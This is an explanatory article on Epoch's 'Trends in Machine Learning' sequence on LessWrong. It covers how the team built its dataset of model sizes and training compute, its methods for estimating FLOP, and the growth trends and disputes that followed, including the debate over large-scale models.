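# Epoch's "Trends in Machine Learning" sequence on LessWrong

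## The sequence, its authors and its dataset

*Trends in Machine Learning* is a set of seven posts on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long discussed the risks of AI, and on its sister site for technical research, the Alignment Forum. Jaime Sevilla, then at the University of Aberdeen, and a growing group of collaborators wrote them in 2021 and 2022. The posts measure the size of machine learning models since the 1950s and the amount of computation used to train them. They also explain how to estimate both quantities when a developer does not publish them, and project the growth of both several decades ahead.

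LessWrong calls an ordered set of posts a sequence. Most of the group went on to found Epoch (now Epoch AI), a research organisation that studies the pace of AI development. The contents page of *Trends in Machine Learning* presents the posts as Epoch publications. The purpose stated there is to improve AI governance and help set better priorities in work on AI risks.

### What the posts count

A parameter is a number inside a model that training adjusts, and the parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size. In a simple neural network, most parameters are weights on the connections between one layer and the next, so a layer that connects 4,096 inputs to 128 outputs has 4,096 × 128 = 524,288 weights. Running that layer once takes about a million operations, because the computer multiplies by each weight and adds up the results. Each addition or multiplication is one floating-point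 operation, or FLOP. Chip speed is measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second.

Training compute is the total FLOP of the final training run. Developers often train a model several times to find good settings, but papers seldom report those trial runs, so the dataset leaves them out. It also leaves out the compute used to run the model once it is deployed.

These quantities grow roughly exponentially, and the posts mostly express their growth as a doubling time. A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year, which is about 1.5 for a doubling time of 20 months and 4 for one of 6 months. Over a decade, the first quantity grows by a factor of 64 and the second by a factor of about a million. The posts also use orders of magnitude, which are factors of ten.

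In its introduction to the sequence, Epoch names parameters, compute and data as the core of its research because of work on scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the resources that go into it. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly with more parameters, training data and compute. If that holds generally, a record of these inputs gives some indication of the pace of progress, even across decades in which systems did such different things that nobody can compare their results directly.

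Parameter counts came first largely because they were easy to get. In *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón (2021) explained that a reader can usually find the count in a paper or work it out from the model's description. They hoped the counts would help separate progress from better algorithms and progress from bigger models, but conceded that training compute and dataset size were arguably more important measures.

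A reader had already argued against parameter counts when the dataset was still a draft. Some large models, such as Google's Switch Transformer, use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each input activates only a small part of the network. The reader roughly guessed that perhaps 20 billion of 1.3 trillion parameters are used on a given input, whereas nearly all of the 175 billion in OpenAI's GPT-3 can be used. On a chart of parameter counts, the first model looks far larger than the second, although it does far less computation per input. The reader suggested plotting FLOP instead, and the project more or less did so. The following year, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) listed the fundamental factors of progress as compute, data and algorithmic advances, and no longer included parameters.

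### The seven posts

A November 2024 copy of the contents page lists the following posts, out of chronological order. The sequence's page on LessWrong still had the same introduction in November 2026.

1. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, 16 February 2022, by Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos, Lennart Heim, Marius Hobbhahn, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. It announces the paper of the same name, which divides the history of training compute into three eras.
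2. *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, 19 June 2021, by Sevilla, Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón. It presents the first version of the dataset and the growth in model size.
3. *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, 20 January 2022, by Sevilla, Heim, Hobbhahn, Besiroglu and Ho. It is a guide to two ways of working out training compute from published details.
4. *What's the backward-forward FLOP ratio for Neural Networks?*, online by 13 December 2021, by Hobbhahn and Sevilla. It compares the cost of the two halves of a training step: running the model on an example, and working out how to correct it.
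5. *How to measure FLOP/s for Neural Networks empirically?*, autumn 2021, by Hobbhahn. It tests how much of a chip's advertised speed a training run really achieves.
6. *Projecting compute trends in Machine Learning*, 2022, some time after the February paper, by members of the same team. It simulates the training compute of the largest models up to 2080.
7. *Compute Trends — Comparison to OpenAI's AI and Compute*, 12 March 2022, by Besiroglu and others of the team. It adapts an appendix of the paper, on why the growth rate differs from the one OpenAI published in 2018.

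Posts 3, 4 and 5 are supporting work. The team needed a way to estimate FLOP from scattered technical details before it could analyze trends.

### From a spreadsheet to a research group

The project began as a spreadsheet of parameter counts. In *Parameter count of ML systems through time?* (April 2021), Sevilla wrote that he and Villalobos had gathered counts for just over 100 systems, which they believed was already the largest such collection. They wanted one system for each year from 2000 to 2020 in each main field. They asked volunteers for about an hour a week, and anyone who could work out the parameter count of an image-recognition network from its architecture was qualified to help.

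Two months later the collection had 139 systems, dating from 1952 onwards, and Cerón had joined. In the June post the three offered $5 for every mistake found or system added, up to $600 in all. They thanked the Spanish branch of effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited resources, for giving the project a place to start. Sevilla recruited more volunteers on the movement's forum to attend weekly meetings, read assigned papers and enter what they found in the spreadsheet. He recommended the work as a first project for people curious about scaling laws.

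Compute estimates followed over the rest of 2021. Sevilla posted an early one, by Ho, together with a chart of 108 systems. To estimate the compute used to train a group of DeepMind agents, Ho multiplied eight chips per agent by the chip's peak speed of 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a utilization rate of 0.1 (the share of that peak the run achieved), 32 agents, and 7.3 million seconds of training. The result was 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

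Ho called two of those numbers "guesstimates". He reconstructed the training time, about 85 days, from step counts in DeepMind's paper. He took the figure of 32 agents from an earlier paper on the same training technique, whose experiments had used between 10 and 80. With 10 agents the total drops to about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and with 80 it rises to about 2 × 10^23. That range is tolerable on a chart that spans some twenty orders of magnitude, but it is wider than usual, since the team later judged most of its estimates accurate to within a factor of about two.

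By the end of 2021 the dataset was titled *Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning* and had nine named contributors. Heim published his own series of posts on compute that autumn, and had done part of his research on a summer fellowship at Stanford. Six of the nine wrote the February 2022 paper. They came from six institutions in Britain, Germany, Spain and the United States. The paper gave compute estimates for 123 systems, about three times as many as any earlier dataset. Some entries came, with permission, from three other projects that were tracking large models.

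Epoch was founded in April 2022, after at least six of the seven posts had appeared, so the label "publications from Epoch" is retrospective. It introduced itself in June in *Announcing Epoch*. Its seven founders were the six people who wrote the compute paper and a software engineer, Edu Roldán. Sevilla became director. According to Epoch's impact report for 2022, it had by then grown to 13 people, many of them part-time, funded by a $1.96 million grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy.

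### Which models got in

For the 2021 post, Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón loosely selected systems they considered notable, guided by citation counts, paper-of-the-year awards and whether later work treated a paper as seminal. When a paper described several sizes of the same model, they normally recorded the one it presented as the main version, or else the largest.

For the compute paper, the team formally defined a "milestone model". The system had to have an explicit learning component, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one notability criterion: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance on the state of the art, or deployment in a notable setting. Sevilla's example of notable deployment was a model running inside the Bing search engine. Candidates came from literature reviews, the benchmark site Papers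 With Code, histories of the field, earlier datasets, the most-cited conference papers and individual suggestions.

For models from 2020 onward, the team relied on its own judgement, because a paper published in 2021 had had at most a year to collect a thousand citations and nobody could yet say which systems would matter historically. This is hard to avoid in any dataset that runs up to the present, but it matters because the newest models sit at the end of the trend line, where they affect its slope most, and they are the ones forecasters care about most.

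After selection, the team also removed models whose training compute was more than two standard deviations below the average, on a logarithmic scale, for models published around the same time. These mostly came from young research areas such as poker and the card game Hanabi. The paper's counts are inconsistent. Its text lists five exclusions out of 123 models, a chart marks seven, and the main figure plots 121 models. A difference of two or four models doesn't affect the results, but anyone who tries to reproduce the figures will encounter the discrepancy.

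One reader of the announcement on the Alignment Forum suspected that a slightly different sample of papers could lead to "wildly divergent conclusions". Sevilla replied that an exhaustive list was not feasible, and that the team had tried excluding different papers without changing the results much. This answers part of the worry, but it can't show how the results would change if models missing from the spreadsheet were added.

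### Which way the biases run

The team acknowledged that the dataset over-represents academic publications, because companies disclose less about closed commercial systems and some papers omit details needed to estimate compute, such as training time. It also over-represents work in English, which the team thought a minor problem because nearly all notable models have an English-language paper. According to the 2021 post, its compilers had also favoured work on vision, language and games; papers that stated their parameter counts clearly (often models built to test how large a model could get); and systems they "personally found interesting or impressive".

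The effect on the growth rate is less certain. Sevilla and colleagues expected that their preference for large, recent models made their estimated doubling times too long, because compute seemed to be growing more slowly in the largest models than in the rest. If so, a bigger sample with more small experiments would show faster growth in recent years.

For the decades before 2010 they expected the opposite. Obscure papers from the 1960s are harder to find than those from the 2000s, so the papers added in a larger sample would come mostly from the later years. They would pull down that end of the trend line and make growth look slightly slower, whereas papers added evenly across all years would lower the whole line without changing its slope. The same thing should happen after 2010, when obscure papers are even more plentiful, and would work against the first effect. Sevilla and colleagues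 do not estimate which effect is stronger, so the direction of the overall bias in the recent trend is unclear.

The reasoning behind each estimate is in a note in its spreadsheet cell, so anyone can check it. The team had received few corrections since publishing the data, which could mean that there were few errors or that few people had looked for them.

### Training data, the subject without a post

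The introduction to the sequence lists data alongside parameters and compute, and the compute paper ends with a promise to study dataset sizes next, but none of the seven posts studies them. Epoch published its later work elsewhere, starting with the follow-up on model size, *Machine learning model sizes and the parameter gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, July 2022).

*Trends in Training Dataset Sizes* and *Will We Run Out of Data?* came out in late 2022, with Villalobos as lead author. The second compared the growth of training datasets with the stock of text and images on the internet. It projected that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026, low-quality text between 2030 and 2050, and images between 2030 and 2060. In 2024, Epoch revised the forecast for text. It estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens (the words and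 word fragments that language models process) and expected developers to be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032. The date moved later partly because of evidence that carefully filtered web pages can work as well as hand-picked sources, and that a model can learn from the same text several times.

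## How the authors estimate training compute

Sevilla and colleagues describe two ways to estimate training compute when a developer does not report it, both taken from OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute*. One starts from the model's architecture and the amount of training data, the other from the chips used and how long they ran. They recommend the first method where possible, because a chip's actual speed during training is hard to guess. Ideally, one uses both methods and compares the results.

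### Counting operations

The forward pass runs the network on an example, and the backward pass works out how to correct its weights. The forward pass takes about two FLOP per connection and the backward pass about twice as many, so the two together cost three times as much as the forward pass alone. Multiplying by the number of examples and the number of epochs (complete runs through the data) gives the total:

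training compute ≈ 2 × connections × 3 × examples × epochs

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. The model uses each parameter about once per token, so the parameter count approximates the number of connections. A forward pass takes 2 × 175 billion = 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token, and a forward and backward pass together take three times that, or 1.05 × 10^12 FLOP. The token count already includes repeated text, so the number of epochs is 1. Training on 300 billion tokens therefore takes about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

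In some designs, the number of parameters can't stand in for the number of connections. A convolutional network, long the usual choice for images, slides the same small filter across the whole picture, so it has far more connections than parameters. A word embedding is a large table of parameters that turns each word into a list of numbers, but it requires no operations because the computer only looks up a row. Recurrent networks repeat the calculation for each item in a sequence, so the total has to be multiplied by the sequence's length. Dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training, hardly changes the count because the software usually multiplies those neurons by zero instead of skipping them.

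### Why the backward pass costs twice as much

In *What's the backward-forward FLOP ratio for Neural Networks?*, Hobbhahn and Sevilla derived the factor of two from the equations of backpropagation, the standard algorithm for the backward pass. At each layer, the software calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights and how it depends on the layer's inputs. The software uses the second result to calculate corrections for the previous layer. Each calculation is a matrix multiplication about as large as the one in the forward pass. The first layer has no previous layer, so it requires only the calculation for its weights.

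The software then has to apply the corrections. If F₁ is the forward FLOP of the first layer, F₂ the forward FLOP of all the others and U the cost of updating the weights, then

backward / forward = (F₁ + 2F₂ + U) / (F₁ + F₂)

With the simplest update rule, U is two FLOP per weight. The software pays this cost once per batch, the group of examples it processes before changing the weights. In a network of ordinary fully connected layers and a batch of one example, U is about as large as the whole forward pass. With a large batch it is negligible, and in convolutional networks it is negligible anyway, because they have few weights for the amount of computation they do. This leaves four cases:

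| | Negligible weight update | Large weight update |
|---|---|---|
| Most computation in the first layer | 1:1 | 2:1 |
| Most computation in later layers | 2:1 | 3:1 |

Modern networks have many layers and train on large batches, so their ratio of backward-pass to forward-pass compute is close to 2:1. More elaborate update rules barely change this. Hobbhahn and Sevilla estimate that Adam, a popular one, takes about 18 FLOP per weight, while the forward and backward passes on a batch of 25,000 tokens take about 150,000 FLOP per weight.

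Hobbhahn checked the formula on small networks that he designed to produce extreme ratios. One had a single input, so its first layer required almost no computation. Its ratio reached 3:1 with small batches and fell towards 2:1 as the batches grew. Another had 150,528 inputs and nearly all its weights in the first layer, and its ratio fell towards 1:1. The software he used to count operations had known faults, and he acknowledges that he could have made a mistake. But his main argument is algebraic and doesn't depend on the measurements.

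A commenter on LessWrong argued that the backward-forward ratio should always be 3:1 for dense networks, because each connection takes one operation in the forward pass and one in each of the two backward calculations. One of the authors replied that this makes the ratio 2:1. Both had the arithmetic right, but the commenter's 3 counts the forward and backward passes together, which is the 3 in the formula for training compute.

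Another reader objected that FLOP counts might mislead, since software that derives the backward pass automatically could take ten times as long as the original function. The authors replied that this overhead is a distraction when comparing methods across decades of hardware, but has to be accounted for when estimating compute from running time.

### Estimating from chip time

The formula based on hardware is

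training compute ≈ training time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization rate

Sevilla and colleagues demonstrate it on Image GPT, an OpenAI model that generates pictures. OpenAI reported that one version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. The chip's peak speed is 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s and a day has 86,400 seconds, so at a utilization rate of 0.3 the estimate is

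0.3 × 125 × 10^12 × 2,500 × 86,400 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

OpenAI supplied only the 2,500 days. The peak speed comes from Nvidia's data sheet and applies to 16-bit arithmetic on the chip's tensor cores, circuits specialised for multiplying matrices. OpenAI had not reported which number format it used, so the team assumed 16-bit, reasoning that a large company has engineers who can make training efficient. They chose a utilization of 0.3 rather than 0.4 because tensor cores reach full speed only when the network's dimensions suit them.

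The number format can matter more than the utilization rate. In the team's table of typical chips for 2018, the average peak speed is 9.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers and 1.1 × 10^14 for 16-bit ones, so a wrong guess could throw an estimate off by a factor of nearly twelve. As a rule of thumb, they assumed 32-bit for work before 2019 and the fastest format for large corporate models after that. After a couple of PhD students told them that their approach to optimizing training runs was something like "I press the train button and wait", they suggested assuming the software's default settings for academic work.

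Some papers don't name the chip. For these, the team used the average speed of the chips in other papers from the same year, based on an analysis of 35 publications.

### Measuring the utilization rate

No training run reaches the peak speed on the chip's data sheet. Chips wait for data from memory, which has improved more slowly than processors, and when many chips work together they also wait for one another. Sevilla and colleagues recommended assuming 30% of peak speed for large language models and 40% for other networks.

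Part of the evidence came from Hobbhahn, who trained 13 image-recognition networks on a Tesla P100, an Nvidia chip available through Google's online notebook service. To calculate the utilization rate, he needed the running time and the number of FLOP, and the FLOP were harder to count. Several tools gave consistent counts for the forward pass, but the only one he got to work for the backward pass as well was a profiler, a program that records what the chip does during training. It counted some operations as zero FLOP and others several times, including a single operation in one network that it counted 16 times.

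Some tools count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation and others count them as two, so their results can differ by a factor of two. Hobbhahn converted the counts to a common basis and deleted the duplicates, but he could not restore the operations the profiler had missed.

Most of the corrected utilization rates fell between 0.3 and 0.75. He also calculated the rates without the faulty profiler's counts, by tripling another tool's figure for the forward pass, and got similar results for realistic batches. This agreement supports both the rates and the factor of three.

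MobileNet and EfficientNet had utilization rates below 0.04. Hobbhahn thought the profiler had miscounted an unusual type of layer in them. However, their rates were low in all his calculations, including the one that used the other tool's count, so a miscount by the profiler is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Both networks are designed to need few operations, and the chip may really have spent most of its time waiting for memory.

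Hobbhahn ran these small experiments on a single chip, and wrote that he had no experience in estimating FLOP and might have made "rookie mistakes". A reader later asked whether the profilers had improved, and he replied that he had not tested them again.

For large training runs, Sevilla and colleagues relied on utilization figures from other groups. Researchers at Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft had reached 43% to 52% with large language models, and Google reported 56.5% for its chatbot model LaMDA. A Google-led study put GPT-3 at 25%. In a draft report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra had assumed 10% for developers who don't try hard to optimize and 25% for large projects that do. Ho used Cotra's 10% figure in his estimate for the DeepMind agents. Using the recommended 30% would have underestimated LaMDA's compute by about half and overestimated GPT-3's by about a fifth.

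### How far to trust the estimates

A few models had enough published detail to apply both methods, and the two estimates never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. This is good evidence that the methods work, since they start from almost entirely different information. Sevilla and colleagues based the compute paper's factor-of-two margin of error on this comparison, and allowed for that margin when they fitted trends. But the comparison could include only well-documented models, and the error could easily be larger where someone had to guess the chip, number format and utilization rate.

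Plain mistakes are another source of error, and the guide itself contains a large one. Its first worked example is a network that reads sequences of 20 images. A convolutional layer processes each image and passes the result to an LSTM, a type of recurrent layer. The convolutional layer has 16 filters with 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 weights each, and it applies them at 200 × 200 = 40,000 positions. At two FLOP per connection, that is

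2 × 125 × 16 × 40,000 = 1.6 × 10^8 FLOP per image

This agrees with the guide's table of layer formulas. The worked example, however, gives 1.024 × 10^12, which is 6,400 times as large, because its formula uses the area of the whole image (400 × 400) instead of the area of the filter (5 × 5).

Because of this mistake, the guide also drops the LSTM from the total as negligible next to the convolution. It correctly puts the LSTM at 1.31 × 10^9 FLOP per image, which is almost 90% of the two layers' combined 1.47 × 10^9 or so. Training runs for 10 epochs of 100 batches, with 128 sequences of 20 images in each batch. Multiplying by three to include the backward pass gives a training compute of about 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP. The guide gives 7.86 × 10^18, some 700 times too much.

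The example based on the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, contains a smaller error. Each token enters the network as a list of 1,024 numbers, but the calculation uses 64 as the input size of the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Using 1,024 in the guide's formula raises the total from 7.0 × 10^18 to about 9.3 × 10^18 FLOP. This error is negligible compared with the general uncertainty in the estimates, as is the error from the appendix on recurrent networks, which still uses a factor of 3.5 instead of 3.

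The examples show that five authors and their reviewers could miss that an estimate was wrong by a factor of hundreds when they had no second estimate to compare it with. Because the examples are teaching material, they aren't evidence that entries in the dataset are wrong by similar amounts.

The estimates cover only the final training run, which Sevilla and colleagues thought mattered most to anyone trying to reproduce a model. At the largest companies, this now leaves out most of the computation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and somewhat under $500 million on the final run of GPT-4.5. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5 in its final run, but more once experiments are included.

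### Epoch's current rules

*Estimation*, a page in the documentation for Epoch AI's current database, keeps both formulas, and Epoch still prefers counting operations. The usual range for utilization in large training runs is now 30% to 50%. For mixture-of-experts models, Epoch counts only the connections in the experts that are active on a given input, which addresses the objection readers had raised. Epoch doesn't adjust for number format, so a 16-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one, although it takes fewer resources to perform.

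The page also repeats the faulty convolution formula in the table of layers that contributors are supposed to use. For a 224 × 224 image and a 3 × 3 filter, the formula gives a result more than 5,000 times too high. A reviewer would probably catch that, since the checks in Epoch AI's earlier manual, the *Epoch Database Guide*, include comparing a model's compute with that of other models from the same year. A threefold or fourfold error would be much harder to notice.

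The main change is in how Epoch states its uncertainty. The earlier manual labelled entries "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative" without numbers. Since June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the labels have stood for 90% confidence intervals. "Confident" now means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. An estimate that requires a guess only about utilization normally still counts as "Confident". The estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, is less certain because its developers trained it for a week on one V100 but did not report the number format, which could change the result fourfold. GPT-4 is "Speculative" because Epoch had to rely on second-hand reports of its hardware and training time. The top of the range for such a model is nearly 1,000 times the bottom, far more than the factor of two that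 the team expected for most models in 2022.

When developers disclose little, Epoch may have better evidence about the hardware than about the model. Epoch estimated GPT-4.5's training compute from a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. The evidence for the cluster's size included satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. The two high figures together give 4.6 times as much chip time as the two low ones, before any guess about utilization.

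Epoch can also estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known, and uses the curve to estimate how much compute would normally produce the model's score. It checks the fit against results it held back, and combines the estimate with what it knows about the developer's hardware. Because these estimates already assume a relationship between compute and benchmark scores, studies of that relationship have to exclude them.

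This method works only if the undisclosed model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the models used for comparison. For leading language models from 2024, Epoch therefore compared them only with models at least roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. But a closed model's efficiency is usually unknown, and efficiency can change quickly. Epoch roughly estimates that the training techniques behind reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, let developers cut the initial training on large datasets about tenfold without losing performance. A curve fitted to older models would overestimate such a model's compute about tenfold.

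Training compute has also become harder to define. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch has left open whether the smaller model's training compute should include the compute that went into the larger one.

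## The growth found in model size and training compute

### Model size

The first trend the team found was in model size. In June 2021, Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón plotted their 139 systems by date and size and estimated the growth rates by eye. From 2000 until some time between 2016 and 2018, model size doubled every 18 to 24 months in all the fields they looked at. The doubling time for language models then fell to 4 to 8 months.

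They found no jump in model size around 2012, the usual date for the start of the deep learning revolution, when a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. They took the steady growth as weak evidence that no sudden algorithmic improvement caused the revolution, and that neural networks had kept improving until they overtook other methods. This is a lot to infer from model size. The year after this study, the team found that training compute did start growing faster at about the time of AlexNet, so a real change in the field can fail to show up in parameter counts.

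The 4-to-8-month figure is apparently a correction. A reader noticed that the trend lines on the original chart fitted the points badly, especially for games, and seemed to follow the largest recent models. The plotting software had fitted an exponential curve to the raw parameter counts by minimizing squared errors, so a 10% error on a 100-billion-parameter model counted far more than a 100% error on a million-parameter model. In a fit to the logarithms of the counts, an error of a factor of two counts the same at any size.

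The team redrew the lines and revised its estimates, but seems to have missed one. The copy of the post on Epoch AI's website gives a doubling time for language models of 4 to 8 months in two places and 3 to 5 months in another. Doubling every 3 months means 16-fold growth a year, while doubling every 8 months means less than threefold growth.

In the July 2022 follow-up, Villalobos and colleagues fitted the trend properly, using 237 systems from all fields. Model size doubled every 39.7 months from 1952 to 2018 and every 4.0 months from 2018 to 2022. But they noticed that very few models after 2020 had between 20 and 70 billion parameters. When they treated the models above this gap as a separate group, the doubling time for the rest rose to 8.0 months, and the models above the gap showed no growth. The estimated recent growth rate therefore differs by a factor of two depending on whether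 the largest models are fitted separately, and the same problem arises with training compute.

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI safety research, suggested that model size jumped mainly because the largest experiments moved to a different field. They were in vision from 2012 to 2015, then in games until 2019, and then in language. Shah thought that their compute had grown smoothly throughout, but game-playing systems use far more compute per parameter. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, had fewer parameters than AlexNet but used almost 100,000 times as much compute. On Shah's account, the largest models therefore stopped growing while the largest experiments were in games, and grew sharply when developers put similar amounts of compute into language models.

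Other readers worked out why AlphaZero needs so much compute. It generates its own training data by playing against itself, and runs the network about 800 times per move in games of roughly 200 moves. Its convolutional layers also reuse each parameter at all 361 points of a Go board, so a forward pass takes 722 FLOP per parameter, compared with perhaps 10 to 15 for AlexNet.

Shah admitted that his explanation didn't work for vision, where AlexNet's success led to no comparable jump in model size. He guessed that researchers' reliance on one fixed image dataset, ImageNet, had limited the size of useful models. The compute data fit his account fairly well. From 2009 to 2022, training compute doubled every 6.0 months in vision and every 4.8 months in language, a much smaller difference than in model size. The 13 game-playing systems showed no consistent trend.

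### Three eras of training compute

For the compute paper, Sevilla and colleagues used log-linear regression. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute over time, and the slope of that line, in orders of magnitude per year, gives the doubling time in months:

doubling time = 12 × log₁₀(2) / slope ≈ 3.6 / slope

A slope of 0.63, for example, corresponds to 5.7 months.

The team estimated the uncertainty in the slopes with the bootstrap, which refits the line to random resamplings of the data. In each of 1,000 samples, some models appear several times and others not at all. The team also multiplied every compute estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2 to account for its margin of error. The intervals below contain the middle 95% of the results.

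| Period | Models | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All (19) | 21.3 | 17.0 to 29.3 | 1.5× |
| 2010 to 2022 | Regular-scale (72) | 5.7 | 4.3 to 9.0 | 4.3× |
| Late 2015 to 2022 | Large-scale (16) | 9.9 | 7.7 to 17.1 | 2.3× |

Before 2010, training compute grew roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that transistor counts on chips double about every two years. That rate would be expected if researchers spent similar amounts on ever better machines. The estimate uses only 19 models from 58 years, but OpenAI had also found a doubling time of about two years for the period before 2012.

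Growth after 2010 was much too fast for better chips to explain. OpenAI attributed it mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

Sevilla and colleagues start the Deep Learning Era in 2010 because by then some researchers were training large networks on graphics chips, and a few deep networks had beaten the best previous results. Starting it in 2012 instead makes little difference to the doubling time of training compute, which is 5.6 months from 2010 and 5.7 months from 2012 with all models included.

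Compute that doubles every 5.7 months grows about 40-million-fold in 12 years. But Sevilla and colleagues wrote in an online summary that it had grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010, which would require doubling every 4.3 months. They may have compared an ordinary model from 2010 with one of the largest from 2022.

The Large-Scale Era begins with AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, in late 2015. The large-scale models use either 10 to 100 times or 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the main trend, depending on the passage of the paper. Their compute grew more slowly, so the regular-scale models were catching up.

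### The dispute over large-scale models

The team first picked out the large-scale models by looking at the chart, and then looked for a rule that would reproduce the selection. For each model they calculated a Z-value:

Z = (log compute − average log compute of models from within two years) / standard deviation

Models from the new era with a Z of at least 0.76 became large-scale.

A reader on the Alignment Forum found the distinction "rather suspicious", saying the team seemed to have relabelled a handful of the most expensive models each year. The reader asked why, for instance, Microsoft's Turing NLG, GPT-J, and Google's GShard and Switch Transformer were not classed as large-scale.

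Sevilla replied that the suspicion was reasonable, and described the selection as half intuition and half convenience. He listed 13 models that could go on either side of the line, including three of the reader's four. But he stood by the distinction, because he thought companies had abruptly raised their budgets for a few flagship models around 2016, and a single trend explained that jump less well. He also conceded that the paper should have shown the effect of other thresholds, and the team then added such a test for the years 2016 to 2022:

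| Threshold | Large-scale models | Their doubling time (months) | Regular-scale doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 (7.6 to 21.9) | 6.0 (4.6 to 8.5) |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 (7.8 to 19.5) | 6.0 (4.6 to 8.6) |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 (8.3 to 22.1) | 6.7 (4.9 to 9.9) |

So the growth rates hardly depend on the choice of threshold. But this doesn't answer the reader's objection that there might be no real division between the large-scale models and the rest. Any threshold will split the models into a higher and a lower group. If all the models came from a single bell-shaped distribution, about 22% would have a Z above 0.76. The team's rule selected 20 of 83, or 24%, so the number of large-scale models is no evidence that they form a separate category.

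The difference in growth rates is better evidence, but it's hard to tell from the paper how strong it is. The main results give intervals for doubling times of 4.3 to 9.0 months for regular-scale models and 7.7 to 17.1 months for large-scale ones. These overlap, so both groups could have grown at the same rate. However, a more detailed table in the paper gives a narrower interval of 5.1 to 6.2 months for regular-scale models from 2010 to 2022, which doesn't overlap with the large-scale interval.

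The wider interval may be a mistake. The same row of the main results has the regular-scale trend ending at 2 × 10^18 FLOP, but twelve years of growth at the stated rate would take it past 10^22. It would explain both problems if the team had copied these numbers from a fit that stopped around 2016.

A fairer comparison covers the same years for both groups. From 2016 to 2022, the training compute of regular-scale models doubled every 5.9 months (4.4 to 7.9) and that of large-scale models every 10.7 months (7.9 to 25.6). The intervals only just touch, but they are weaker evidence of a real difference than they would normally be, because they don't account for the team having chosen the groups by looking at the same data. Sevilla and colleagues wrote that the slower growth of the large models might be noise and that they were not confident in the distinction. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Training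 compute of frontier AI models* replaced the Z-value with a simpler rule that selects the ten models with the most compute at any given time.

### OpenAI's faster trend and Lyzhov's stall

In 2018, OpenAI reported that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than tenfold a year. Its sample of about 15 systems ran from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, a later version of DeepMind's Go program, in 2017. Compute grew 300,000-fold over those five years. OpenAI chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time.

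Growth then seemed to stop. Alex Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled about ten times from 2015 to 2018, but less than once from 2018 to 2021. GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov estimated that staying on OpenAI's trend would have required a model with 100 times the compute of GPT-3, costing $200 million to $1.5 billion.

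The case for a stall depended on a few uncertain estimates. An earlier LessWrong estimate for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, was 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly on OpenAI's trend. Lyzhov got 2 × 10^23, mainly by using DeepMind's later journal paper and counting 12 agents instead of 600. Another reader then pointed out a confusion between chips and the boards that hold them, and lowered the figure to 6 × 10^22. This is a fortieth of the original estimate, which strengthens the case for a stall.

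The new dataset largely confirms OpenAI's result for the years that OpenAI studied. Across the dataset's 31 models from September 2012 to December 2017, training compute doubled every 3.7 months, with an interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months. More data alone therefore can't explain the slower rate that Sevilla and colleagues found for the whole decade.

Epoch considered two explanations. A single trend may have slowed, with the doubling time rising from 3.7 months before the end of 2017 to 4.5 months afterwards. Or large-scale models may have started a separate trend in late 2015, while the training compute of regular-scale models kept doubling at about the same pace, every 4.5 months before the end of 2017 and every 4.2 months afterwards. In that case, OpenAI's trend line was too steep because it mixed the two groups.

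The team preferred the split because Lyzhov had shown that the single trend failed to predict what came after 2017, and because they believed a drastic change in funding had led to the large-scale models. They cite rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. These figures support a jump in spending, but they fall over time, so AlphaGo Zero looks more like a one-off than the start of a steady rise in budgets.

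Splitting the data doesn't remove the slowdown either. The large-scale models doubled every 3.0 months up to December 2017 and every 8.7 months after that, so the slowdown appears in the field's most expensive models instead of in the field as a whole.

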